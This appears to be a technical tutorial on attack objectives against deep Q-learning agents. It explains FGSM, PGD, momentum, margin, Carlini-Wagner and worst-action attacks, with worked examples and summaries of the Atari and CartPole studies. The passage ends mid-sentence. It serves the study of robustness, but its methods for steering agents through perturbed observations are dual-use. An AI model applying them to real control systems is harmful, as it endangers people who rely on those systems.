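# Attack objectives against deep Q-learning policies under small input perturbations

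## Deep Q-networks, altered observations and the basic attack problem

Deep Q-learning trains a neural network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), to act in a game or control task by estimating how much reward each available action will bring. An attacker can make the network choose very badly by computing small changes to its input, often too faint for a person to notice. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a standard DQN that averaged 21 points at the video game Pong, the highest possible score. When an attacker could shift each pixel by at most 1/255 of the range from black to white, the average fell to −21, the lowest possible score.

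To compute such a change, the attacker needs an attack objective, which is a quantity to maximize or minimize. Choosing one is fairly easy for an image classifier, because each image has a correct label and the attacker wants the classifier to output a different one. A game-playing agent has a ranking of actions at each step but no correct label. Its success depends on the total reward it collects over the whole game, which a single wrong move may not affect.

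### Q-values and the choice of action

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a numerical reward. The total reward over an episode, such as one game, is the return. Training usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the network's estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions.

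Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the DQN. Their training rule rests on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. If the estimates were perfect, Q(s, a) would equal the expected value of

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just collected, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between the two sides. The network takes only the observation as input and has one output per action, so a single pass gives all the Q-values at once. The games that Mnih and colleagues used had between 4 and 18 actions.

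At test time the rule for acting is simple:

chosen action = the a with the largest Q(s, a).

The preferred action is the one that this rule picks on the unaltered observation. The action gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values. The agent's choice depends only on which Q-value is highest, so adding 5 to all of them leaves the action unchanged. When the top two are nearly equal, a small change that reverses their order changes the action.

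Because scores differ so much between games, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. Their network's Q-values therefore estimate a discounted count of positive rewards minus negative rewards. This limits their use as a guide to damage, because an action that forfeits a large bonus can have as high a Q-value as one that forfeits a small bonus.

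### The input in Atari tests

Most experiments on attacking DQNs use Atari 2600 games and preprocess the frames in much the same way. Mnih and colleagues converted each raw frame, a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, to grey, shrank it and cropped it to 84 by 84, then stacked the last four frames as the network's input. Four consecutive frames let the network infer movement and approximate speed, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, whereas a single frame of Pong shows only the ball's position and not its direction. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), the first study to attack trained Atari agents in this way, used the same input with brightness scaled to between 0 and 1.

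The observation thus contains 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, while the network outputs at most 18 scores. An attacker can therefore try to shift a few scores by making small changes to many input numbers.

### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker can do. Here the victim is a trained agent whose weights stay fixed during the attack. At each step the environment is in some true state s, and the attacker replaces the observation s with s + δ. The perturbation δ must satisfy

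‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖·‖ is a norm, a measure of size, and ε is the budget. The victim takes the action with the largest Q(s + δ, a). The environment then moves on from s, the state it was really in, as if nothing had happened to the observation.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that steers by GPS. An error in the position reading does not move the car, but the car may drive into a wall if it plans its route from the wrong position. Random sensor noise also produces errors, but an attacker picks the worst error within the budget. Zhang and colleagues allow any set of permitted observations around s, such as all those within a sensor's known tolerance. In their experiments, they use a norm to measure the size of the change to the observation and a budget to limit it.

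A perturbation can harm the agent only by changing its action. If the agent still prefers the same action at s + δ, the attack has no effect at that step, however much the Q-values change. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) argue more generally that altering the agent's observations amounts to replacing its policy, and that the attacker can choose only among the policies that permitted perturbations produce. For a DQN at a single step, the attacker chooses among a few actions and may be unable to induce some of them.

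An attack at one step can affect later ones, because a wrong action leads to a different next state, where the attacker can perturb the input again. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts these effects, which compound along the trajectory, with supervised learning, where each input is handled separately. Q-values are therefore an imperfect guide for an attacker who keeps attacking, because they estimate the reward that follows if the agent acts by its ordinary policy from the next step on.

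*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets of attack: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. An attack on the environment changes the world itself, for instance the mass or length of a robot's parts, and the agent observes the changed world correctly. An attack on actions alters the agent's command after the agent has chosen it. An attacker who corrupts the data or rewards during training causes the agent to learn a different network. The attacks covered here begin after training has ended.

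Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute how each Q-value responds to each pixel. Sun and colleagues assume a more limited attacker, who knows the policy and can observe states, actions and rewards, but does not know the environment's dynamics and cannot change the environment directly. In a black-box attack, the weights are hidden. Huang and colleagues handled that case by training their own network on the same game, computing perturbations for it, and applying them to the victim. They considered both an attacker who knew the victim's training algorithm and the harder case of one who did not.

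### Norms and budgets

The size of a perturbation δ depends on the norm used to measure it, so a budget should specify the norm. The max norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute change to any single input. The Euclidean norm ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the sum norm ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes. If inputs are scaled from 0 to 1, a max-norm budget of 1/255 lets every number in the Atari observation change by up to one grey level of an 8-bit image.

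A perturbation that uses this full allowance on all 28,224 inputs has a Euclidean norm of about 0.66 and a sum norm of about 111. Huang and colleagues matched their budgets this way, multiplying ε by √d for the Euclidean norm and by d for the sum norm, where d is the number of inputs. The resulting perturbations look quite different. With a sum-norm budget of 111, for example, the attacker can flip about 110 values from black to white and leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

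### The general problem and two ways to solve it

The attacker's task at a single step now has a compact form:

maximise L(s + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

L is the attack objective, and an attacker who wants to minimize a quantity uses its negative as L. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) present this fixed-budget form alongside an older one, in which the attacker looks for the smallest δ that changes the output. The older form measures how close the victim is to a different decision. Huang, Zhang, Sun and their respective colleagues all fix the budget and measure how much reward the victim loses.

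Single-step objectives are functions of the Q-values, or of probabilities computed from them, because the chosen action cannot serve as L, at least for gradient-based methods. The action stays constant over whole regions of input and jumps between them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues ran into this problem with DQNs.

The cheapest solver is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, devised for image classifiers:

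δ = ε · sign(∇L(s)).

Here ∇L(s) is the gradient of L with respect to the input, and the sign function replaces each entry with +1 or −1 according to its sign. Every pixel therefore moves by the full ε in the direction that raises L.

The reason for discarding the sizes is easiest to see when L is linear. Write g₁, …, gₙ for its slopes, so that

L(s + δ) = L(s) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ.

Under a max-norm budget, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, independently of the others. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), where it contributes ε|gᵢ|. Changing one input doesn't reduce how far the others can move, so the attacker uses even the inputs with small slopes. If the slopes have average size m, the total gain is εmn, which grows with the number of inputs n even though no single input moves by more than ε. For the Atari observation and ε = 1/255, the gain is about 111m. Random noise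 has a much smaller effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If all the slopes had the same size, random signs would typically shift L by about 0.66m, which is 168 times less.

Other norms call for other steps. Under a Euclidean budget a large change to one input uses up allowance that the others could have had, and the best step on a linear function follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε:

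δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂.

When the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs is limited, the attacker first changes the input with the steepest slope. If that input reaches the end of its range, the attacker moves to the one with the next steepest slope.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression. For deep networks it is an approximation, and they argued that it works because these networks behave in a largely linear way. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that ordinary inputs and their FGSM versions lay in different linear regions of the network, with more bending along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM still fools many networks, so this is evidence against the explanation more than against the method, but it is a reason to distrust a single long step and to recompute the gradient along the way.

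Projected gradient descent (PGD) does that. The attacker starts at s, or at a random permitted point near it, and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)) ).

The step size α is usually smaller than ε, and the method recomputes the gradient at each point xₖ. The projection Π returns the result to the permitted set. For a max-norm budget, it clips each input to within ε of its original value. For a Euclidean budget, it shortens δ to length ε if δ is longer than ε. The method is called descent because it descends on −L. Each iteration requires another gradient computation, and an attacker targeting an agent has to repeat these computations at every step of the game.

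In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much PGD's starting point matters. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses were tightly bunched, with no extreme outliers. The loss also levelled off after a small number of iterations. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would find much better solutions. Their evidence comes from image classifiers with a standard classification loss, so it carries over to Q-networks only by analogy. PGD also improves only the search for a high L. If a high L does not go with lost reward, finding a higher one need not reduce the victim's reward.

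### A three-action example

An invented case, small enough for hand calculation, helps in comparing the objectives. Suppose that a victim has three actions and that its observation consists of three numbers, which the attacker changes by δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃. Its Q-values are linear in those changes:

| Action | Q-value on the altered observation | Q-value with no change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 + 10δ₁ − 4δ₂ − 4δ₃ | 1.0 |
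| B | 0.9 + 10δ₁ + 4δ₂ | 0.9 |
| C | 0.6 + 10δ₁ + 4δ₃ | 0.6 |

The attacker has a Euclidean budget of 0.1, so δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃² may not exceed 0.01. Without an attack, the victim takes A. The action gap is 0.1, and C has the lowest Q-value. The first input moves all three Q-values together, the second changes the difference between A and B, and the third changes the difference between A and C. Under the Euclidean norm, a larger change to one input leaves less of the budget for the other two, whereas a max norm would limit each input separately. Because the Q-values are linear in the inputs, the scaled-gradient step gives the exact optimum for any objective that is a weighted sum of the Q-values.

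### Four families of objective

The preferred-action objective, called MinBest in some papers, is to make the victim less likely to take its preferred action. The worst-action objective, or MinQ, is to make the victim take the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. The deviation objective, called MaxDiff or MAD, is to move the network's outputs or action distribution as far as possible from their unaltered values. The return objective is to minimise the victim's return over the whole episode, taking later attacks into account. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses a trained attacker for this objective.

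## Lowering the score of the preferred action

The preferred-action objective came almost unchanged from image classification. An attacker alters an image to increase the loss used to train the classifier, which is the cross-entropy between its output probabilities and the correct label. A DQN has no correct label, and it outputs Q-values rather than probabilities. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) conjectured that DQNs would still share the weakness of classifiers, because stochastic gradient descent trains both in much the same way. Their attack interfered with a DQN during training. Huang and colleagues then found substitutes for the label and the probabilities, and attacked trained agents.

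### From class labels to action scores

Huang and colleagues used the preferred action, written a* from here on, as the label. They assumed that the agent plays well, so the action it ranks highest on the unaltered observation is a good one. They point out that attackers use the same shortcut against classifiers when they don't have the true labels, taking the classifier's own prediction as the label.

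With the preferred action a* as the label, the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of a*. A DQN's policy gives its top-ranked action a probability of 1 and every other action 0, so this loss is 0 where a* ranks first and infinite where another action overtakes it. Like the chosen action itself, the loss has zero gradient, which makes the probabilities hard to use in an attack.

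Huang and colleagues obtained a usable slope by passing the Q-values through a softmax:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/T),

where the sum runs over all actions b and T is the temperature, which they set to 1. The attacker then maximises

L(s + δ) = −log π(a* | s + δ),

with a* fixed in advance from the unaltered observation. The softmax appears only in the attacker's calculation. The victim still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

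The gradient of this loss shows what the attacker is pushing on:

∇L = (1/T) · Σ π(a | s) · (∇Q(s, a) − ∇Q(s, a*)), summed over a ≠ a*.

Each term is the direction that raises one rival action's Q-value relative to that of a*, weighted by the rival's softmax probability. Adding the same amount to every Q-value does not change the probabilities, so the attacker uses none of the perturbation budget to do this.

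In the three-action example, the softmax probabilities of A, B and C at T = 1 are 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26. The direction that raises B relative to A is (0, 8, 4), and for C it is (0, 4, 8). The weighted sum is about (0, 3.85, 3.49). Scaled to the Euclidean budget of 0.1, it gives

δ ≈ (0, 0.074, 0.067),

and the altered Q-values are about 0.44 for A, 1.20 for B and 0.87 for C. The victim takes B. In the true state it values B at 0.9 and A at 1.0, so by its own estimate the attack has cost it 0.1.

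The attack needs to lower the score of the preferred action relative to its rivals. Minimising Q(s + δ, A) directly, without the softmax, gives the step δ ≈ (−0.087, 0.035, 0.035), which uses most of the budget on the first input and lowers all three Q-values together. A falls to −0.15 and B to 0.17, so B leads A by 0.32, compared with 0.76 when the attack uses the cross-entropy.

### Temperature and the scale of Q-values

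A classifier is trained through a softmax, so its scores are on a scale that suits a softmax. DQN training doesn't use a softmax. The scale of the Q-values depends on the rewards and the discount factor, and the attacker chooses T. *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (2018) notes that limiting rewards to between −1 and +1 stops the Q-values from growing too large. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the discounted sum of rewards can still reach 100.

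Only the ratio Q/T enters the softmax, so multiplying all rewards by 100 has the same effect on the probabilities as dividing T by 100. If the three-action victim had Q-values of 100, 90 and 60, with slopes 100 times as steep, it would behave exactly as before. At T = 1, however, the softmax probability of B would be about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.000045, and that of C about e⁻⁴⁰. The gradient would saturate, and its length would drop from 5.2 to 0.04, even though every Q-value would respond 100 times as strongly to the input.

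This much saturation does not weaken FGSM or the scaled-gradient step, because both discard the gradient's length, but it does change the gradient's direction. C's weight is almost zero, so the scaled-gradient step becomes δ ≈ (0, 0.089, 0.045) and almost entirely promotes B. A very high temperature instead gives B and C nearly equal weight.

When the action gap exceeds roughly 100 times T, single-precision arithmetic rounds the rivals' probabilities to exactly zero, and the attacker again has no gradient. Saturation causes problems at much smaller gaps for any method that weighs L against the size of the perturbation, because the size penalty outweighs a nearly flat L. An attacker who knows the victim's Q-values can avoid both problems by choosing T in proportion to the typical action gap.

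### The first tests on Atari agents

Huang and colleagues tested the objective on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents for each game with three algorithms: DQN, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). TRPO and A3C are policy-gradient methods whose networks output action probabilities directly, so the attacker doesn't need to add a softmax. All the agents had the same network architecture, with two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 256 units, so differences between them don't come from the architecture.

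Five policies were trained for each pairing of game and algorithm, each from different random starting weights. Those that scored within 80% of the best were kept, up to three per pairing. For some pairings, such as Seaquest with A3C, only one policy met this threshold. Each reported result is the undiscounted return averaged over ten complete runs of the game, called rollouts. The attacker computed each perturbation with a single FGSM step, using a version for the max, Euclidean or sum norm.

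Returns fell substantially for every game and every algorithm. In many cases, a max-norm budget of ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. That budget is about a quarter of one grey level, so rounding the input back to 8 bits removes the perturbation. An attacker would therefore have to alter the input after the rescaling step.

At the same ε, the sum-norm attack did the most damage. At ε = 0.001, the attacker can turn 28 inputs from black to white. In a Pong example, the optimal sum-norm perturbation added a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point. A person could see such a change, so Huang and colleagues recommend this norm only where the attack can be visible.

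The DQN agents were more susceptible than the TRPO and A3C agents, most clearly under the max norm in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The experiments do not establish why, but it may be because a DQN switches actions as soon as another action has the highest Q-value, while a policy that samples its actions changes its behaviour gradually. Because the experiments used at most three policies per pairing and ten rollouts per result, the ranking of the algorithms is less certain than the finding that all of them fail.

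In their black-box tests, Huang and colleagues paired every attacker's network with every victim. The attack did the most damage when the attacker had the victim's own weights, less when it used a network trained with the same algorithm, and least when it used one trained with a different algorithm. Even in the last case, returns dropped significantly in most games, especially at larger ε, and under the sum norm, lacking the victim's weights made little difference in most pairings. The preferred-action objective probably suits this kind of transfer because two competent agents will often prefer the same action, and the attacker only has to make the victim choose a different one, no matter which.

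*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) studied FGSM attacks on trained agents at about the same time and also found that very small perturbations easily fool them.

### Iterated steps and momentum

Zhang and colleagues attack DQNs with PGD on the same cross-entropy loss, taking K steps of size ε/K from the unaltered observation. These steps can't move any input value by more than ε in total, so the attacker doesn't need clipping to stay within the max-norm budget. But an input value reaches the edge of its range only if its gradient keeps the same sign in all K steps, because a step in the opposite direction cancels one of the others.

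Flipping signs are the problem that momentum addresses. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, trace the development from iterated FGSM, through a version with momentum for image classifiers, to Korkmaz (2020), in *Nesterov Momentum Adversarial Perturbations in the Deep Reinforcement Learning Domain*. The attacker keeps a running direction v and updates it before each step. Write sₖ for the observation after k steps. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update as

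vₖ₊₁ = μ · vₖ + g / ‖g‖₁, where g = ∇L(sₖ + μ · vₖ),

sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + α · vₖ₊₁ / ‖vₖ₊₁‖₂.

μ sets how much of the previous direction is kept at each step. At μ = 0, this is ordinary gradient ascent with steps of fixed length α. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm prevents a single large gradient from dominating the others. It also means that a saturated softmax does no harm unless the gradient is exactly zero.

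With ordinary momentum, the attacker measures the gradient at sₖ, whereas with Nesterov momentum, the attacker measures it at sₖ + μ · vₖ, roughly where the momentum is about to carry the observation. If the loss has started to decrease at that point, the new gradient corrects the direction one step earlier.

When the gradient points the same way at every step, as it does for a linear function, momentum gives the same direction as a single step. Momentum can help when the gradient's direction changes between steps, as one would expect in a highly nonlinear deep network.

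### The margin between two actions

The attacker can also do without probabilities and maximise the lead of the best rival directly:

M(s + δ) = max Q(s + δ, a) − Q(s + δ, a*), with the maximum over a ≠ a*.

On the unaltered observation, this margin is the negative of the action gap. It is positive exactly when the victim stops choosing a*, so the attacker can use its sign to check whether the attack has worked. Its gradient is the difference between two Q-value gradients, with no exponential that could shrink it toward zero. Multiplying the rewards by 100 does not change the gradient's direction, and the attacker does not have to choose a temperature. Defenders can use the same margin as a training penalty.

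Korkmaz (2024) shows how closely the two objectives are related. Written out, the cross-entropy is

L = log Σ exp(Q(s + δ, b)/T) − Q(s + δ, a*)/T.

When T is small, the largest Q-value dominates the sum, and L comes close to

( max Q(s + δ, b) − Q(s + δ, a*) ) / T,

with the maximum over all actions b. For n actions, T · L exceeds the bracketed difference by at most T · log n. With the 18 actions of the largest Atari games and T = 1, that is up to 2.9, which is large beside an action gap of, say, 0.1. At the temperature that Huang and colleagues used, then, the cross-entropy may be a rough stand-in for the margin.

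The maximum in the bracketed difference also includes a*, so the difference is zero as long as a* has the highest Q-value. An attacker who optimized it directly would again have no gradient to follow. The softmax avoids this by smoothing the maximum, and M avoids it by excluding a*.

In the three-action example, B is the best rival and the gradient of M is (0, 8, 4). One scaled step gives δ ≈ (0, 0.089, 0.045) and puts B ahead of A by 0.79, slightly more than the 0.76 from the cross-entropy at T = 1. The cross-entropy produced the same step when the rewards were multiplied by 100.

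The drawback of the margin objective is that it considers only one rival action at a time. If the input barely affects the runner-up's score but strongly affects the third action's score, a margin step targets the wrong rival. Cross-entropy at moderate T gives both some weight. An attacker who prefers the margin can repeat the calculation for each rival and keep the best result, but this requires up to 17 gradients per step in a game with 18 actions.

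### The smallest change that produces a chosen action

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, dropped the fixed budget and looked for the smallest δ that makes an image classifier output a chosen class t. Gradient methods cannot handle the requirement "the output is t" directly, so Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the network outputs t. They listed seven candidates for f, some using softmax probabilities and others using the raw scores that enter the softmax.

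For a DQN the Q-values play the part of raw scores. With a target action t, the candidate that uses the margin between raw scores becomes

f(s + δ) = max( 0, max Q(s + δ, a) − Q(s + δ, t) ), with the inner maximum over a ≠ t,

and the attacker solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(s + δ).

The constant c sets how much weight the optimization gives to making the attack succeed relative to keeping the perturbation small. If c is too low, the solver barely changes the observation and the attack fails, but if c is too high, the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attacker searches over values of c to find the smallest perturbation that still works.

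The switch from cross-entropy to the margin matters more here than under a fixed budget, because L now competes with a size penalty. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) reports that Carlini and Wagner replaced the cross-entropy because they had seen its gradients vanish. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) adds that f is exactly zero once t has the highest score, so the solver then only has to shrink δ. The cross-entropy towards t never quite reaches zero, so the solver would keep putting part of its effort into increasing t's lead.

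A perturbation that has shrunk this far leaves the target action t with a score only slightly above the others, and a little noise may reverse the order. The usual remedy is a confidence parameter κ. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the solver then keeps increasing the lead of t until it reaches κ. If the scores are Q-values, κ is in units of discounted reward, so the same κ is a much stricter requirement in a game with small action gaps than in one with large ones. Korkmaz (2024) set κ to 10 for Atari agents.

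Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, adapts the method to Q-networks and describes it as a search for the smallest change that produces a target action. The formula is looser and only requires the highest-ranked action to differ from a*. Korkmaz applied it to agents that Zhang and colleagues' method had trained to withstand changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, and found smaller perturbations that still changed the chosen action. A changed action does not necessarily lower the agent's score, but the result shows that these agents are less stable under small perturbations than their training was meant to ensure. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also list a variant that produces sparser perturbations by adding a penalty on the sum norm of δ.

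The three-action example shows how much the required perturbation can depend on the target action. To make the victim take B, the attacker needs a perturbation slightly larger than 0.011, along the direction (0, 8, 4). To make it take C, the attacker has to make C's Q-value exceed those of both A and B. The smallest perturbation that brings C to a tie is δ ≈ (0, −0.017, 0.058), where all three Q-values equal 0.83. Its size is 0.061, more than five times that needed for B. A deep network has no such formula for the smallest perturbation, so the attacker has to run many gradient steps for each trial value of c, at every frame of the game.

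### Any rival will do

A perturbation of size 0.061, well within the budget of 0.1, could have made the victim take C, a loss of 0.4 by the victim's own estimate. The cross-entropy and margin steps both made it take B instead, a loss of 0.1. Both objectives depend only on how far a* has fallen behind the other actions, not on how bad the replacement is.

Lowering the score of an agent's preferred action may do little harm, because its second choice may be almost as good. The same approach is usually enough against a classifier, since any label other than the correct one counts as an error. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, sees no prior reason to think a changed action hurts the agent, and therefore defines a high-sensitivity direction by its effect on return. Shifting the observations along this direction must greatly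 reduce the expected return, while a random shift of the same size must leave it nearly unchanged.

The objective even tends to produce mild replacements. If the scores of all other actions are equally sensitive to the input, the runner-up is the easiest to promote, and the victim estimates that choosing it loses the least value. A low temperature strengthens this tendency, and the margin objective makes it explicit by comparing the preferred action only with the runner-up.

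Yet the same objective halved the returns of Huang and colleagues' agents. Their attacker perturbed every frame, so the losses could add up to more than the Q-values at any one step suggest. In Pong, a paddle that repeatedly makes the second-best move may end up far from the ball. The damage therefore depends on the game as well as the size of the perturbation. The attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik et al., 2017) responds to this by targeting a specific replacement, and tries to raise the probability of the action with the lowest Q-value.

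## Steering the agent to the action it values least

An agent's Q-values rank its actions from best to worst, whereas an image classifier has no worst label. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik and colleagues define a perturbation as adversarial if it makes the agent more likely to take the worst action, the one with the lowest Q-value in the current state.

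### The loss for a chosen target

Write a_w for the action with the lowest Q-value on the unaltered observation. The attacker passes the Q-values through a softmax, as in the preferred-action attack, but now minimises the cross-entropy towards a_w:

J(s + δ) = −log π(a_w | s + δ).

Moving the observation in the direction that lowers J fastest means following

−∇J = (1/T) · Σ π(a | s) · (∇Q(s, a_w) − ∇Q(s, a)), summed over a ≠ a_w.

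Each term raises the value of a_w relative to that of one other action, weighted by the other action's softmax probability. The attacker has to raise the value of a_w above that of every other action, not just a*.

In the three-action example, a_w is C. The direction that raises C relative to A is (0, 4, 8), and relative to B it is (0, −4, 4). With weights of 0.39 and 0.35, the sum is about (0, 0.15, 4.51). The second input almost drops out, because increasing it helps C against A but hurts C against B. Scaled to the budget of 0.1, the step is

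δ ≈ (0, 0.003, 0.100),

and the altered Q-values are about 0.59 for A, 0.91 for B and 1.00 for C. The victim takes C, which it values at 0.6 in the true state, so by its own estimate it loses 0.4. The preferred-action attack cost it 0.1 with the same budget.

The scale of the Q-values also affects this attack. If the rewards are 100 times as large and T stays at 1, the preferred-action gradient nearly vanishes, but the gradient towards C stays large because A's weight is almost 1. B's weight is close to zero, so the attacker effectively raises C above A and ignores B. The step becomes δ ≈ (0, 0.045, 0.089), which changes the Q-values to about 46, 108 and 96, and the victim takes B. A second gradient step would help because B now has the highest Q-value and therefore most of the weight.

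### Searching along the gradient

Pattanaik and colleagues don't simply take the longest step that the budget allows. Their victims use double Q-learning, which keeps a second, slowly updated copy of the network (the target network) to reduce the overestimation of Q-values. At each step of the episode, the attacker does the following:

1. Find the victim's preferred action on the true observation s, and record its Q-value as the value to beat.
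2. Compute the gradient of J at s and divide it by its Euclidean length, which gives a direction d.
3. Draw a random number nᵢ between 0 and 1, and form the candidate observation sᵢ = s − ε · nᵢ · d.
4. Run the victim's network on sᵢ to find the action aᵢ that it would take there.
5. Look up Q(s, aᵢ), the value of that action in the true state. If it is below the lowest value so far, keep sᵢ.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a fixed number of draws, and show the victim the last candidate kept.

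The gradient and the values come from the target network, and the predicted action comes from the network the victim uses to act. The printed algorithm leaves ε out of step 3, but the random-search version in the same paper includes it.

The attacker tests every candidate perturbation on the victim's network before using one, whereas the single-step FGSM attack used by Huang and colleagues does not check whether the perturbation changes the action. The search takes little computation, since it needs only one gradient and some forward passes. If no candidate makes the victim take a_w, the attacker uses the one that leads to the worst action found.

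However, all the candidates lie on one line, so the search can't correct a poor direction. In the example with rewards 100 times as large, no step length within the budget makes the victim take C, because C overtakes B only at a length of about 0.17.

### CartPole and Mountain Car

Pattanaik and colleagues tested the attack on two small control tasks. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and receives a reward of 1 for each time step the pole stays balanced. In Mountain Car, the agent drives an underpowered car out of a valley and loses 1 per time step until it reaches the goal or 500 steps have passed. The observations are physical measurements rather than images, with four numbers in CartPole and two in Mountain Car.

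They compared four attacks. The first was the gradient search described above. The second, which they call naive, draws random noise instead of following a gradient and keeps the candidate whose action has the lowest value in the true state. The third takes repeated gradient steps and uses the final observation without comparing candidates. The fourth was the attack of Huang and colleagues. In the published curves, the gradient search did the most damage to the deep Q-learners, followed by the naive search and then the other two.

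The ranking favours the new attack but does not isolate the effect of its objective. The two best attacks score candidates by their value in the true state, while the two weakest do not. Random noise with this check even beat repeated gradient steps without it, so much of the advantage may come from the check rather than from the cross-entropy towards a_w. Random search is also easier with two or four input numbers than with the 28,224 of an Atari observation, where random changes mostly cancel, as the linear calculation for FGSM showed.

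A second comparison replaced the deep network with radial basis functions, which are smooth bumps centred on a grid of points. This learner, which estimates each Q-value as a weighted sum of the bumps, withstood the attacks better than the deep network. Pattanaik and colleagues suggest that the outputs of deep networks with piecewise-linear units change abruptly between nearby inputs, while the bumps interpolate smoothly. The explanation is plausible, but the two learners also differed in size, training length and update method. The grid had only three divisions per input in CartPole and four in Mountain Car, so the result is weak evidence about whether smooth functions would remain robust at the size Atari requires.

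### Reading the value in the true state

Steps 4 and 5 of the search apply the victim's Q-function to the altered observation to predict which action the victim will take, and to the true observation to estimate how much return the victim will lose by taking it. These two uses are easy to confuse, as Pattanaik and colleagues did in the continuous-action version of their attack.

When actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the attacker cannot list them and pick the worst. Pattanaik and colleagues attacked deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method that trains two networks: an actor π(s), which outputs the action, and a critic Q(s, a), which estimates its value. They searched along the gradient

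∇Q(s, π(s)) = ∂Q/∂s + (∂Q/∂π) · (∂π/∂s).

The first term describes how the value would change if the agent were really in a different state. The second describes how the altered observation changes the action and, through it, the value. An attacker who alters only the observation can't move the agent to another state, so the first term should be left out.

Zhang and colleagues removed it. With s₀ as the true state and sₖ as the altered observation after k steps, their update is

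sₖ₊₁ = sₖ − η · proj[ ∇Q(s₀, π(sₖ)) ],

where the gradient is with respect to sₖ, η is the step size and proj enforces the budget. The original differentiated Q(sₖ, π(sₖ)). Zhang and colleagues found the corrected form more successful. They also point out that Pattanaik and colleagues scored their final candidates correctly, at the true state, so the error affected only the direction of the search.

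A one-dimensional example shows how much the direction can matter. Let

Q(s, a) = 5s − (a − s)².

States with a larger s are better, and the best action in each state is a = s. Suppose that the actor always overshoots, with π(s) = s + 0.1, and that the attacker can shift the observation by up to 0.1. If the attacker minimizes Q(sₖ, π(sₖ)), the slope with respect to sₖ is 5, so it lowers the observation by 0.1 to make the state look worse. The agent then takes a = s₀, the best action in its true state, so the attack corrects the actor's error. If the attacker minimizes Q(s₀, π(sₖ)) instead, it raises the observation by 0.1 and the agent overshoots by 0.2. The agent's loss relative to the best action grows from 0.01 without an attack to 0.04.

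The same mistake is possible with a DQN. In the three-action example, lowering the first input by 0.1 makes all three Q-values fall together, so the victim still takes A and loses nothing. The change could be mistaken for severe damage because the highest Q-value drops from 1.0 to 0.

For discrete actions, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) gives the objective in its exact form:

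minimise Q(s, a′) over δ, where a′ is the action with the largest Q(s + δ, a′).

The attacker computes this quantity in steps 4 and 5. Like the chosen action, it has no useful gradient, so the attacker needs the gradient of the cross-entropy to find a direction for the perturbation.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the same separation for a trainable attacker ν, which maps each true state to an altered observation, and a victim that samples its actions. The gradient of the victim's expected return with respect to the attacker's parameters is the average over episodes of

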